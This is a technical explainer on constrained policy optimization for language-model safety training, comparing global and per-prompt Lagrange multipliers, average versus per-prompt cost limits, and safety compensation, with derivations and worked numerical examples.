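# Per-prompt Lagrange multipliers and feasibility in constrained policy optimization

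## How one multiplier enforces an average safety limit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. Ordinarily the goal is to raise one score, the reward. Constrained policy optimization is a branch of reinforcement learning that also keeps a second score, the cost, under a limit. For example, a robot may have to cross a room quickly without hitting anyone, or a chatbot may have to be useful without helping someone build a weapon. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight that converts cost into lost reward and that the algorithm adjusts during training. Most methods keep one weight per limit and apply it everywhere. Researchers have also worked out, mainly on simulated robots, how to give each state its own weight, which for a language model means a separate weight for each prompt. The per-prompt version is a modification of the single-weight method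 and is hard to understand without it.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a problem in which decisions follow one another. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The policy is the system under training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the objective is the expected total reward

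$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that arrive later. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost at each step, an expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ that has the same form, and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Because $J_C$ is an expectation, the limit applies to the average cost over trajectories, and individual trajectories may exceed it.

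A language model fits this framework easily. The prompt is the initial state, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the next state is the text so far with that token appended. The finished response is the trajectory. Only the draw of the prompt and the sampling of the tokens are random, so an expectation over trajectories averages over both prompts and the responses to each prompt. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a whole response as one action and the dialogue history as the state, which suits conversations of several turns. For a single prompt and a single reply, the two descriptions are equivalent.

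### Separate models for reward and cost

This framework reached language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the network scores highly. People judge responses on more than one quality, and these qualities can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and fitted a separate network to each set of rankings. Annotators agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

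The reward model $R(x,y)$ scores how helpful response $y$ is to prompt $x$. It learns only from comparisons, modeling the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ as $\sigma(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

That would make a cost unusable, because a limit needs a meaningful zero. The algorithm has to determine whether the average cost is too high, not just which of two responses is worse. So the cost model $C(x,y)$ is trained on both comparisons and a yes-or-no safety label for each response. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories. Extra terms in the training loss push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. In the first round of the experiments, the sign of the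 cost model's score matched the safety label on 95.62% of test responses; in the second and third rounds, it matched on about 85%. These errors carry over into every later step, because the constraint applies directly to the cost model's scores and only indirectly to actual harm.

The objective also includes a KL penalty, because a policy trained hard against a learned scorer tends to drift into badly written text that still scores well. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the response distributions of the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The developer sets $\beta$.

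### From every response to the average response

The most natural safety requirement is that $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt and every response the model might give. Dai and colleagues first state this strict constraint, then replace it because guaranteeing safety for all possible responses to a prompt is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) also replaces it, because limiting the cost of every possible response makes the problem hard to solve with neural networks.

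One can see why from how a language model produces text. Its output layer gives every token some positive probability, so if even one unsafe response to a prompt exists, the model has some chance of producing it (unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens), and the strict constraint fails. Nor can a finite batch of samples show that no unsafe response remains. An average has neither problem. It has the same form as the reward objective, and the sampled responses that estimate one also estimate the other. The relaxed problem is

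$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d .$$

An average cost of zero still allows many unsafe responses, because very safe responses to some prompts can offset unsafe responses to others (safety compensation). A developer can lower the limit $d$ to leave a safety margin, which the strict constraint did not need. In the notation used here, Dai and colleagues set $d$ to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the second and third; their own formulas use the opposite sign.

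### The Lagrangian and dual ascent

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective by charging for any excess at a rate $\lambda\ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]-d\big).$$

The solution is the policy that maximizes $L$ at the value of $\lambda$ that makes this maximum as small as possible. If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing $\lambda$ lowers its $L$ without bound, so it cannot be the solution. If a policy keeps within the limit, the penalty is at most zero, and $L$ is smallest when the penalty is exactly zero, either because $\lambda=0$ or because the cost equals the limit. $L$ then equals the original objective.

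For a fixed $\lambda$ the problem is ordinary RLHF with a different reward, $R-\lambda C$. The training loop therefore alternates. The algorithm updates the policy for a while against $R-\lambda C$ with a standard method such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). Then it measures the average cost $\hat C$ on fresh responses and moves the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\hat C-d)\big),$$

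with step size $\alpha$. This is dual ascent: $\lambda$ rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while there is slack. The same $\lambda$ then multiplies the cost of every response to every prompt, which makes it a global multiplier.

As an invented example, let $d=0$, $\alpha=0.5$ and the starting multiplier be 0.5, and suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The full answer has reward 3 and cost 1. The guarded answer has reward 1.5 and cost −0.5.

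| Update | λ during policy training | Full answer, R − λC | Guarded answer, R − λC | Average cost measured afterwards | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.05 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.15 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

At first the full answer scores higher, so training favours it. The average cost across all prompts is 1.2, so the multiplier rises by $0.5\times1.2=0.6$ to 1.1, where the guarded answer scores higher. The average is still above the limit after the second update, so the multiplier rises again. By the third, the policy is safer than the limit requires, and the multiplier falls to 1.0, where the two answers tie. The preference on this prompt changed because of the average cost over all prompts. If every other prompt had been harmless, the multiplier could have stayed low and the full answer would still have scored higher.

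Implementations vary around this rule. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, use it almost as written, with a step of 0.5, a limit of 0 and an upper cap on the multiplier, but they take ten steps on the same measured average before each policy update, so a round can move $\lambda$ by five times the excess. In Safe RLHF the update acts on the logarithm of the multiplier instead:

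$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat C_k-d).$$

This keeps $\lambda$ positive without clipping and makes its changes smaller as $\lambda$ gets smaller. $\hat C_k$ is a moving average of the cost model's outputs across batches.

Dai and colleagues also divide the policy loss by $1+\lambda$, subtract half of the KL penalty from the reward, and add the other half to the cost. The policy then maximizes a weighted average of reward and negative cost, with weights $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, while the KL penalty stays at strength $\beta/2$. The penalty therefore keeps its relative strength as $\lambda$ grows, whereas in the textbook Lagrangian a large $\lambda$ scales up the score until the penalty has little effect.

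### What the multiplier settles to

Suppose this is the only prompt, the two answers in the table are the only ones available, and there is no KL penalty. With the limit at 0, the best policy gives the full answer a third of the time and the guarded one two thirds, for an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 2. Tightening the limit to −0.15 forces the full answer's share down to about 23%, which lowers the average reward to 1.85. The reward falls by 0.15 when the limit falls by 0.15, a rate of 1, which is the value of $\lambda$ at which the two answers tied. At the optimum, the multiplier equals the objective lost per unit of tightening.

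If the limit is instead 2, the policy can give the full answer every time, at a cost of 1. Tightening the limit to 1.5 would change nothing, so the multiplier is zero. This is an example of complementary slackness, the condition that $\lambda^*(J_C-d)=0$ at the optimum, which means a multiplier can be positive only where the average cost equals the limit. After training, a multiplier near zero suggests that the safety limit is not affecting the policy, and a multiplier well above zero with an average cost well under the limit means the run has not converged.

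The KL penalty makes the picture smoother. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work out the exact optimum for each $\lambda$, which is the reference model reweighted toward responses with a high net score:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The expected cost of this policy never rises as $\lambda$ increases, which is why dual ascent pushes in the right direction. The cost falls at a rate equal to its average variance within a prompt, divided by $\beta$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore works mainly on prompts for which the reference model produces both safe and unsafe responses, and does little where all the likely responses cost about the same. The optimality of the multiplier assumes that some policy keeps the average cost strictly below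 the limit. The formula describes the exact optimum over all possible policies, which a neural network only approximates after a few PPO steps.

### Evidence from language models

Three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, cut the share of responses that human raters judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. Helpfulness ratings also rose. These improvements reflect the whole pipeline, since each round refitted both scoring models on new labels, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model.

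A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to testing the multiplier itself. Dai and colleagues trained against $R-\nu C$ with $\nu$ held at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This is somewhat surprising because, by the formula above, a fixed weight equal to the optimal $\lambda^*$ has the same optimal policy as the adaptive procedure. Either none of the seven weights was close enough to $\lambda^*$ or the adaptive path itself helped training, and the experiment doesn't show which. The adaptive multiplier does fairly clearly spare a developer who doesn't know $\lambda^*$ in advance from having to search for it.

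The multiplier $\lambda$ changes only after the average has changed, so the policy can break the limit while $\lambda$ catches up, and $\lambda$ can overshoot and oscillate. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on a synthetic problem and a language-model task, a method of this type repeatedly broke the limit during training. Their own method stayed within the limit throughout but earned somewhat less reward.

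The expected-cost form remains in use. Liu and colleagues call it the "standard constrained RLHF objective". Chittepu and colleagues use it without training the model. They estimate one $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts, freeze it, and use $R-\lambda C$ to choose among the model's responses. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) applies the expected-cost form to models that take images and text, and limits two averages where Safe RLHF limits one. It caps the average probability of substantive help over harmful prompts and the average probability of refusal over benign ones. Each limit has its own multiplier under dual ascent, so excessive refusals on benign prompts cannot offset harmful answers elsewhere. But a single multiplier still covers all the harmful prompts, from those the model always refuses to those it usually answers.

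## Choosing whether the limit holds on average, per prompt or per response

A cost limit can apply to every response, to the average cost of the responses to each prompt, or to the overall average cost. Per-prompt multipliers enforce the second. The choice determines which unsafe responses the policy can still produce without violating the limit.

### Three limits and how they nest

Let $c_\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[C(x,y)]$ be the average cost of policy $\pi$'s responses to prompt $x$, and let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of prompts.

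| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| On average | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}[c_\pi(x)]\le d$ |
| Per prompt | $c_\pi(x)\le d$ for every prompt $x$ in $\mathcal D$ |
| Per response | $C(x,y)\le d$ for every prompt $x$ in $\mathcal D$ and every response $y$ with $\pi(y\mid x)>0$ |

At the same threshold $d$, the per-response limit implies the per-prompt limit, because an average of numbers no greater than $d$ is also no greater than $d$. The per-prompt limit implies the average limit for the same reason, with the average taken over prompts.

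A model can meet the limit on average across prompts but exceed it on some of them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, where the model's responses have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, but the response to the second prompt is unsafe. A model can also meet the limit on average for each prompt but exceed it in some responses. Suppose it answers a single prompt safely half the time, at a cost of −3, and unsafely half the time, at a cost of +1. The prompt's average cost is −1, which meets the limit, but a user who asks twice will probably see an unsafe response.

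The wording in this area is loose. In their abstract, Peng and colleagues describe safety constraints "imposed on every prompt", which sounds like the per-prompt limit. But their formal definition of a "critically safe" model requires $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt-response pair, which is the per-response limit. The two readings agree in their two-prompt example because the model gives one response per prompt, but they differ once the model samples its responses.

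The cost function also matters. If $C$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, $c_\pi(x)$ is the probability of an unsafe response to that prompt, and a per-prompt limit of 0.01 caps it at 1%. If $C$ is a graded score that can be negative, very safe responses can still offset unsafe ones to the same prompt under a per-prompt limit. If $C$ is only the positive part of the score and the limit is 0, all three conditions are equivalent, because non-negative costs average to zero only if every cost is zero, except in cases of zero probability.

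### How much an average can hide

The term safety compensation comes from Peng and colleagues. How far the offsetting can go depends on whether costs can be negative.

If a harm measure is never negative and its mean is at most $\mu$, then by Markov's inequality at most a share $\mu/\tau$ of examples can exceed a threshold $\tau$. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a share $\alpha$ can exceed the threshold whenever $\alpha\tau<\mu$, so a limit on the mean guarantees essentially nothing better than Markov's bound. With a mean of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, almost 20% of examples can exceed the threshold.

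The cost model in Safe RLHF gives negative scores, so even this bound no longer holds. One response at −15 offsets three at +5. Scores of roughly that size occur in practice. On a test set of safety prompts, Peng and colleagues measured an average cost of −12.50 for the published Safe RLHF model, but 9.42% of its responses had a cost above zero.

A stricter average limit only partly helps. Lowering the limit from 0 to −3 rules out the pair of costs −10 and +5, but training can meet the new limit by lowering the first cost to −11 and leaving the second at +5. Training tends to reduce cost where doing so loses the least reward, which may not be where the responses are unsafe.

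### A model that passed before training

Peng and colleagues tested what training on the average limit does in such a case. They selected three sets of training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above zero, near zero and below zero. On the last set, the model already met the average limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. They then trained the model on each set with Safe RLHF and with their own method, RePO, which penalizes only the positive part of each response's cost. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and tracked the average cost and the number of unsafe responses in each batch of 128.

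On the prompt set where the model already met the limit on average, they report that training on the average limit did not improve safety further. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each Safe RLHF batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO. They don't say whether the figure of a third comes from this prompt set. If it does, the number of unsafe responses fell somewhat before it stalled. The lack of further improvement is expected under dual ascent, since slack in the average keeps the multiplier low.

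This is decent evidence that compensation happens in practice, but weaker evidence about how to fix it. The same cost model supplied the training signal and counted the unsafe responses. RePO's penalty weight also never decreases, so some of the gap may come from stronger pressure on cost rather than from the form of the constraint. Finally, the comparison is between the average limit and an approximation of the per-response limit, and no run used a per-prompt limit.

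### Dependence on the prompt mix

Alpaca-7B was the same model across the three prompt sets, but whether it met the limit depended on which prompts Peng and colleagues had selected. On their full test set, its average cost was +6.24, so it clearly failed to meet the limit.

The arithmetic is simple. If a share $h$ of prompts is hazardous, with average cost $c_H$, and the rest are benign, with average cost $c_B$, the overall average is

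$$\bar c(h)=h\,c_H+(1-h)\,c_B ,$$

and when $c_B<d<c_H$ it meets the limit as long as

$$h\le h^*=\frac{d-c_B}{c_H-c_B}.$$

With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of 0, $h^*$ is two thirds. The average cost is −8.5 when 10% of prompts are hazardous, −2.5 at 50% and +2 at 80%. In all three cases, the model responds unsafely to every hazardous prompt. A developer could make this model meet the average limit by adding benign prompts to the data.

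Average limits from different training runs are therefore hard to compare. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of safety-unrelated, resolved, unresolved and red-team prompts at the start of every round. The tighter limit in their later rounds applied to a different population of prompts, so a reader can't tell from the change in the limit alone how much stricter the requirement became.

A per-prompt limit depends only on which prompts can occur, not on how often each one does. In practice, frequency still has some effect, because a neural network learns common prompts better than rare ones.

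### Measuring compensation

A developer can check for compensation without retraining anything:

1. Collect evaluation prompts, tag each one as benign or hazardous (or with finer categories), and sample several responses to each at the temperature used in deployment. Sixteen is a reasonable number to start with.
2. Score every response and compute each prompt's mean cost $\hat c(x)$, its standard error and its share of unsafe responses. The last figure catches compensation within a prompt.
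3. Plot the distribution of $\hat c(x)$ and report the share of prompts above $d$, separately for each category. A single overall share moves with the prompt mix just as the average does.
4. Split the average into its two parts, $\mathbb{E}[\hat c(x)]-d=\mathbb{E}[(\hat c(x)-d)_+]-\mathbb{E}[(d-\hat c(x))_+]$, where $(\cdot)_+$ sets negative values to zero. The first part is the excess on failing prompts and the second is the credit from passing ones. In the two-prompt example they are 2.5 and 5.
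5. Compute $\bar c(h)$ for several values of $h$ and find $h^*$. If the verdict flips within the range of mixes that deployment could plausibly bring, the average limit is telling you mostly about the mix.

Noise pushes some borderline prompts over the limit, so it is worth drawing fresh responses for the failing prompts before acting on the list.

Entesari and Fazlyab report results in a similar way. They generate a response to each of 700 held-out harmful prompts and score it by the highest harm probability that a classifier assigns in any category. They then report the share of prompts with scores above 0.4 and several quantiles of the scores. These measures can move in opposite directions. When they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on safe responses, the share above 0.4 fell from 43.0% to 35.0%, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.707 to 0.738.

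Reweighting shows how the mix affects whether a fixed model meets the limit, but measuring how the mix changes the model itself requires retraining at several mixes and testing on the same prompts each time. Entesari and Fazlyab did this by varying the share of harmful examples in fine-tuning data. In a sentiment-classification task, as that share rose from 5% to 50%, the proportion of test prompts above 0.4 rose from 42.5% to 54.6% with plain fine-tuning. With their constraint, it stayed between 31.1% and 34.0%.

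### Limiting the share of failures

That constraint is a chance constraint, which limits how often something goes wrong. It allows at most 5% of safety examples to degrade by more than a set amount relative to the model before fine-tuning. Because it limits only degradation, it preserved the starting model's safety without improving it much, and about a third of the test prompts remained above the threshold.

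A limit on every example implies a chance constraint, but a chance constraint does not imply the average limit, because the permitted 5% of examples can violate the limit by any amount. The average limit does not imply a chance constraint either. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) criticize chance constraints for ignoring the size of each violation and prefer a limit that takes it into account.

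High-confidence guarantees are separate from the choice between average, per-prompt and per-response limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies even the average limit, and adds a statistical guarantee. A developer can be 95% confident that the average cost is below zero even when low costs in some cases offset very high costs in others. According to Chittepu and colleagues, a later method called RAD constrains the distribution of costs through a dominance condition, whereas the earlier methods constrain its mean.

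### When an average is the right target

A limit on the average suits a quantity that adds up across prompts. The computing bill for a chatbot depends on total tokens, so a long answer to one question and short answers to the next five can together meet a length budget. A per-prompt length limit would cut short the answers to questions that need long ones. An average limit also suits the rate of correctly formatted outputs, if a program can easily retry the malformed ones.

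Hounie and colleagues combine the two kinds of target in a re-ranking task, where a model orders text passages by how well they answer a query. They minimize passage length on average but require the relevant passage for each query to outscore every irrelevant one by a margin. Compared with a model trained only for relevance, this cut their length measure from 203 to 183, while the relevance score fell from 0.74 to 0.73. When they enforced relevance through an average or a fixed penalty, they got shorter passages but lost relevance.

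A very cautious answer to one user doesn't offset the harm to another who receives instructions for self-harm. Refusals of benign requests are a less clear case. *Safety as a Budget* caps their average rate, whereas Hounie and colleagues cap the probability of refusal on each safe prompt. An average cap seems acceptable to me if refusals are scattered, but much less so if they always fall on the same topic.

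### Whether finer limits are brittle

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply the limit to the average and argue that enforcing it per sample would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". The concern is reasonable, because a limit on every response is a limit on the highest cost among them, so a single bad score can decide whether the policy passes.

Cost models often give wrong scores. Pandit and colleagues give an example in which the Safe RLHF cost model marks a response as unsafe when it tells a novelist's character to call a locksmith. They partly blame the training data, in which $k$ responses to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons can push the cost of the riskier of two safe responses above zero. If the roughly 15% error rate of the later Safe RLHF cost models fell evenly on safe and unsafe responses,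 about 19 of every 128 safe responses would look unsafe, and a per-response limit would penalize each of them. A per-prompt limit is less sensitive to random errors because they partly cancel when averaged over several responses, but averaging doesn't help when the cost model misjudges a whole topic.

Hounie and colleagues compared an average limit, which has one multiplier, with pointwise limits, which have one multiplier per training example. They used language models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the mean constraint value over the worst 5% of test examples and the mean of the training objective. Lower is better for both.

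| Task | Worst 5%, average limit | Worst 5%, pointwise limits | Objective, average limit | Objective, pointwise limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Choosing when to call a tool | 18 | 9.4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Hounie and colleagues say the objective improved in all three tasks, but their tool-calling results are slightly better with the average limit, though the difference is within the error bars. The improvement in the tail is large in all three tasks. In the re-ranking task, they also tightened the average limit and, separately, raised a fixed penalty, but the largest violations persisted in both cases. In the safety task, pointwise limits reached a 100% refusal rate on harmful prompts and reduced a standard measure of helpfulness by 5%, compared with 9% for the other methods at the same refusal rate.

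They also address outliers and limits that are too strict for some examples. Each example may exceed its limit by a learned amount, and the objective includes a penalty proportional to the square of that amount. In the safety task, a cost model rated 96% of responses harmless under the hard limits, 77% with a high penalty and 60% with half that penalty. The more the limits were relaxed, the closer the model stayed to the helpful one it started from.

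These results count against the claim that finer limits are brittle in general, but they don't fully answer the objection as Pandit and colleagues state it. The safety constraint sets a minimum probability of a given refusal for each harmful prompt. A probability is an average over possible responses, so this is a per-prompt limit, and nothing in the experiment constrains the worst response the model could sample. I would therefore keep the objection for per-response limits and mostly drop it for per-prompt ones. Noise could still be a problem for per-prompt limits. Hounie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, where the probability of a given response can be computed exactly. In reinforcement learning, $c_\pi(x)$ has to be estimated from a few sampled responses, and each prompt's multiplier is updated using only that prompt's samples.

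## Deriving a separate multiplier for each prompt

The average limit is a single constraint with one Lagrange multiplier. A per-prompt limit sets a separate constraint for each prompt, each with its own multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) derives such multipliers for simulated robots, limiting the expected total cost from each possible starting state. A language model starts from a prompt, so the same derivation applies to it once the objective includes a KL penalty. Robot states are continuous, so a table can't list all their multipliers, and Ma and colleagues approximate them with a neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same.

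### Moving the multipliers inside the expectation

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $x$, and let $u_\pi(x)$ be the expected reward on that prompt minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model there. The textbook Lagrangian subtracts one term per constraint:

$$L_{\text{sum}}(\pi,\mu)=\sum_x p(x)\,u_\pi(x)-\sum_x \mu(x)\big(c_\pi(x)-d\big),\qquad \mu(x)\ge 0 .$$

A training batch estimates the first sum, because prompts appear in the batch as often as $p(x)$ says they should. It doesn't directly estimate the second, which ignores how common each prompt is. For a robot, the second sum has infinitely many terms and should run only over feasible states, which nobody knows in advance. Ma and colleagues therefore put the multiplier inside the expectation:

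$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[u_\pi(x)-\lambda(x)\big(c_\pi(x)-d\big)\Big].$$

They show in Theorem 7 that if this version has an optimal policy and an optimal multiplier function, the policy also solves the original problem. To prove this, they multiply each constraint by the probability of its state. A positive factor can't change whether $c_\pi(x)-d$ is above zero, so the rescaled constraints rule out the same policies. The rescaled problem's Lagrangian is the expectation above, and the two sets of multipliers satisfy $\mu(x)=p(x)\lambda(x)$.

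Where $p(x)=0$, the rescaled constraint becomes $0\le 0$, which every policy satisfies. A follow-up from the same group, *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), notes that states outside the initial set have no safety constraint. For a language model, the limit therefore applies only to prompts that can be sampled in training.

The theorem also relies on strong duality, meaning that the Lagrangian problem and the constrained problem have the same optimal value. Ma and colleagues assume this and acknowledge that it may fail in complex environments. Strong duality does hold with a KL penalty, a finite set of prompts and a policy that can be chosen separately for each prompt, provided that some policy keeps every prompt's cost strictly below $d$.

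### Rare prompts learn their multipliers slowly

The multiplier $\mu(x)$ is how much the overall objective falls per unit that $x$'s limit is tightened, while $\lambda(x)$ is how much the objective on $x$ alone falls. If a prompt makes up 1% of the data and has $\lambda(x)=2$, tightening its limit by 0.1 lowers the objective by about 0.2 on that prompt and by about 0.002 overall.

In the expectation form, dual ascent moves a prompt's multiplier only when training draws that prompt:

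$$\lambda(x)\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda(x)+\alpha(\hat c(x)-d)\big).$$

In $n$ draws, the multiplier for prompt $x$ receives about $n\,p(x)$ updates. Over 100,000 draws, with a step size of 0.1 and a steady excess cost of 0.5, the multiplier rises by about 5 for a prompt that appears once in 1,000 draws, but by only about 0.1 for one that appears once in 50,000. The rare prompt can therefore keep violating its limit long after the common ones have settled.

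If the policy is free to differ on every prompt, drawing rare hazardous prompts more often speeds up learning without changing the optimum, because $p(x)$ only scales each prompt's term in the Lagrangian. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses the same expectation form for robots, calls a uniform distribution over the safe set a common starting distribution. The practical algorithm of Ma and colleagues draws states from a buffer of past experience, so a state's weight depends on how often the robot has visited it.

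### The best policy for given multipliers

Once the multipliers are fixed, the Lagrangian is an average of terms that each involve one prompt. A policy that can choose any response distribution for each prompt can maximize each term separately. For a prompt $x$ with multiplier $\lambda$, the term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\lambda d .$$

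The best policy is again the reweighted reference model from the global case, with this prompt's multiplier in place of the shared one. To see why, write it with its normalizing constant:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_x(\lambda)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z_x(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

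Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R-\lambda C=\beta\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_x(\lambda)$. With this substitution, the prompt's term becomes

$$\beta\log Z_x(\lambda)+\lambda d-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Only the last part depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy.

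### Solving for one prompt's multiplier

What remains is a function of a single number, the prompt's dual function:

$$\phi_x(\lambda)=\beta\log Z_x(\lambda)+\lambda d .$$

The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*(x)$ minimizes this function over $\lambda\ge 0$. Chittepu and colleagues write down the same function for each prompt, but they average it over all prompts before minimizing, which gives one global multiplier. Their formulas for the derivatives of the average also hold prompt by prompt:

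$$\phi_x'(\lambda)=d-c_{\pi_\lambda}(x),\qquad \phi_x''(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big]\ge 0 .$$

The slope is the slack in the prompt's limit. It never decreases as $\lambda$ grows, so the function is convex and an algorithm can find its minimum by binary search:

1. Compute the expected cost at $\lambda=0$. If it is at most $d$, the multiplier is zero, because the policy that ignores cost already meets the limit.
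2. Otherwise, double a trial value of $\lambda$ until the expected cost falls below $d$.
3. Halve the interval repeatedly to find where the expected cost equals $d$.

If every response the reference model can produce has a cost above $d$, no policy of this form can meet the limit, so the multiplier grows without bound and the second step never ends.

### A worked example with two prompts

Suppose two prompts are equally common, $\beta=1$ and $d=0$. For each prompt, the reference model answers half the time and refuses half the time.

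| | Reward of answer | Cost of answer | Reward of refusal | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A (benign) | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Prompt B (hazardous) | 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

When there are two responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the probability of each response under $\pi_\lambda$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of its net score minus the other's. The policy therefore answers prompt A with probability $\sigma(2-0.5\lambda)$ and prompt B with probability $\sigma(2-2\lambda)$.

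Without a penalty, the policy answers each prompt 88% of the time, and the average cost is about +0.10. Dual ascent on the average limit raises the global multiplier to about 0.35, where the average cost reaches zero. At that multiplier, the policy still answers B 78% of the time, and A's average cost of −0.57 offsets B's +0.57.

With separate multipliers, each prompt can be considered alone. Both responses to A have negative costs, so A's constraint has slack and its multiplier is 0. B's average cost is zero only if the policy answers half the time. This requires $2-2\lambda=0$, so B's multiplier is 1.

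| Multipliers (A, B) | A answered | B answered | Average cost on A | Average cost on B | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0, 0) | 88% | 88% | −0.56 | +0.76 | 1.43 |
| Global (0.35, 0.35) | 86% | 78% | −0.57 | +0.57 | 1.41 |
| Per-prompt (0, 1) | 88% | 50% | −0.56 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Uniform (1, 1) | 82% | 50% | −0.59 | 0 | 1.21 |

In the last row, a developer raises the global multiplier until B passes. The policy then answers A less often because the refusal has the lower cost, even though neither response to A is unsafe. The drop is small here, but if the cost model gave A's refusal −5 instead of −1, a uniform multiplier of 1 would cut answers to A from 88% to 8%, while A's own multiplier would still be 0. So separate multipliers are most useful where the cost model scores refusals to benign prompts as much safer than good answers.

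The global multiplier also depends on the prompt mix. If B made up 10% of the prompts, the policy would meet the average limit without any penalty and would answer B 88% of the time. If B made up 90%, the global multiplier would be about 0.93 and the policy would answer B 53% of the time. The per-prompt multipliers stay at 0 and 1 in both cases.

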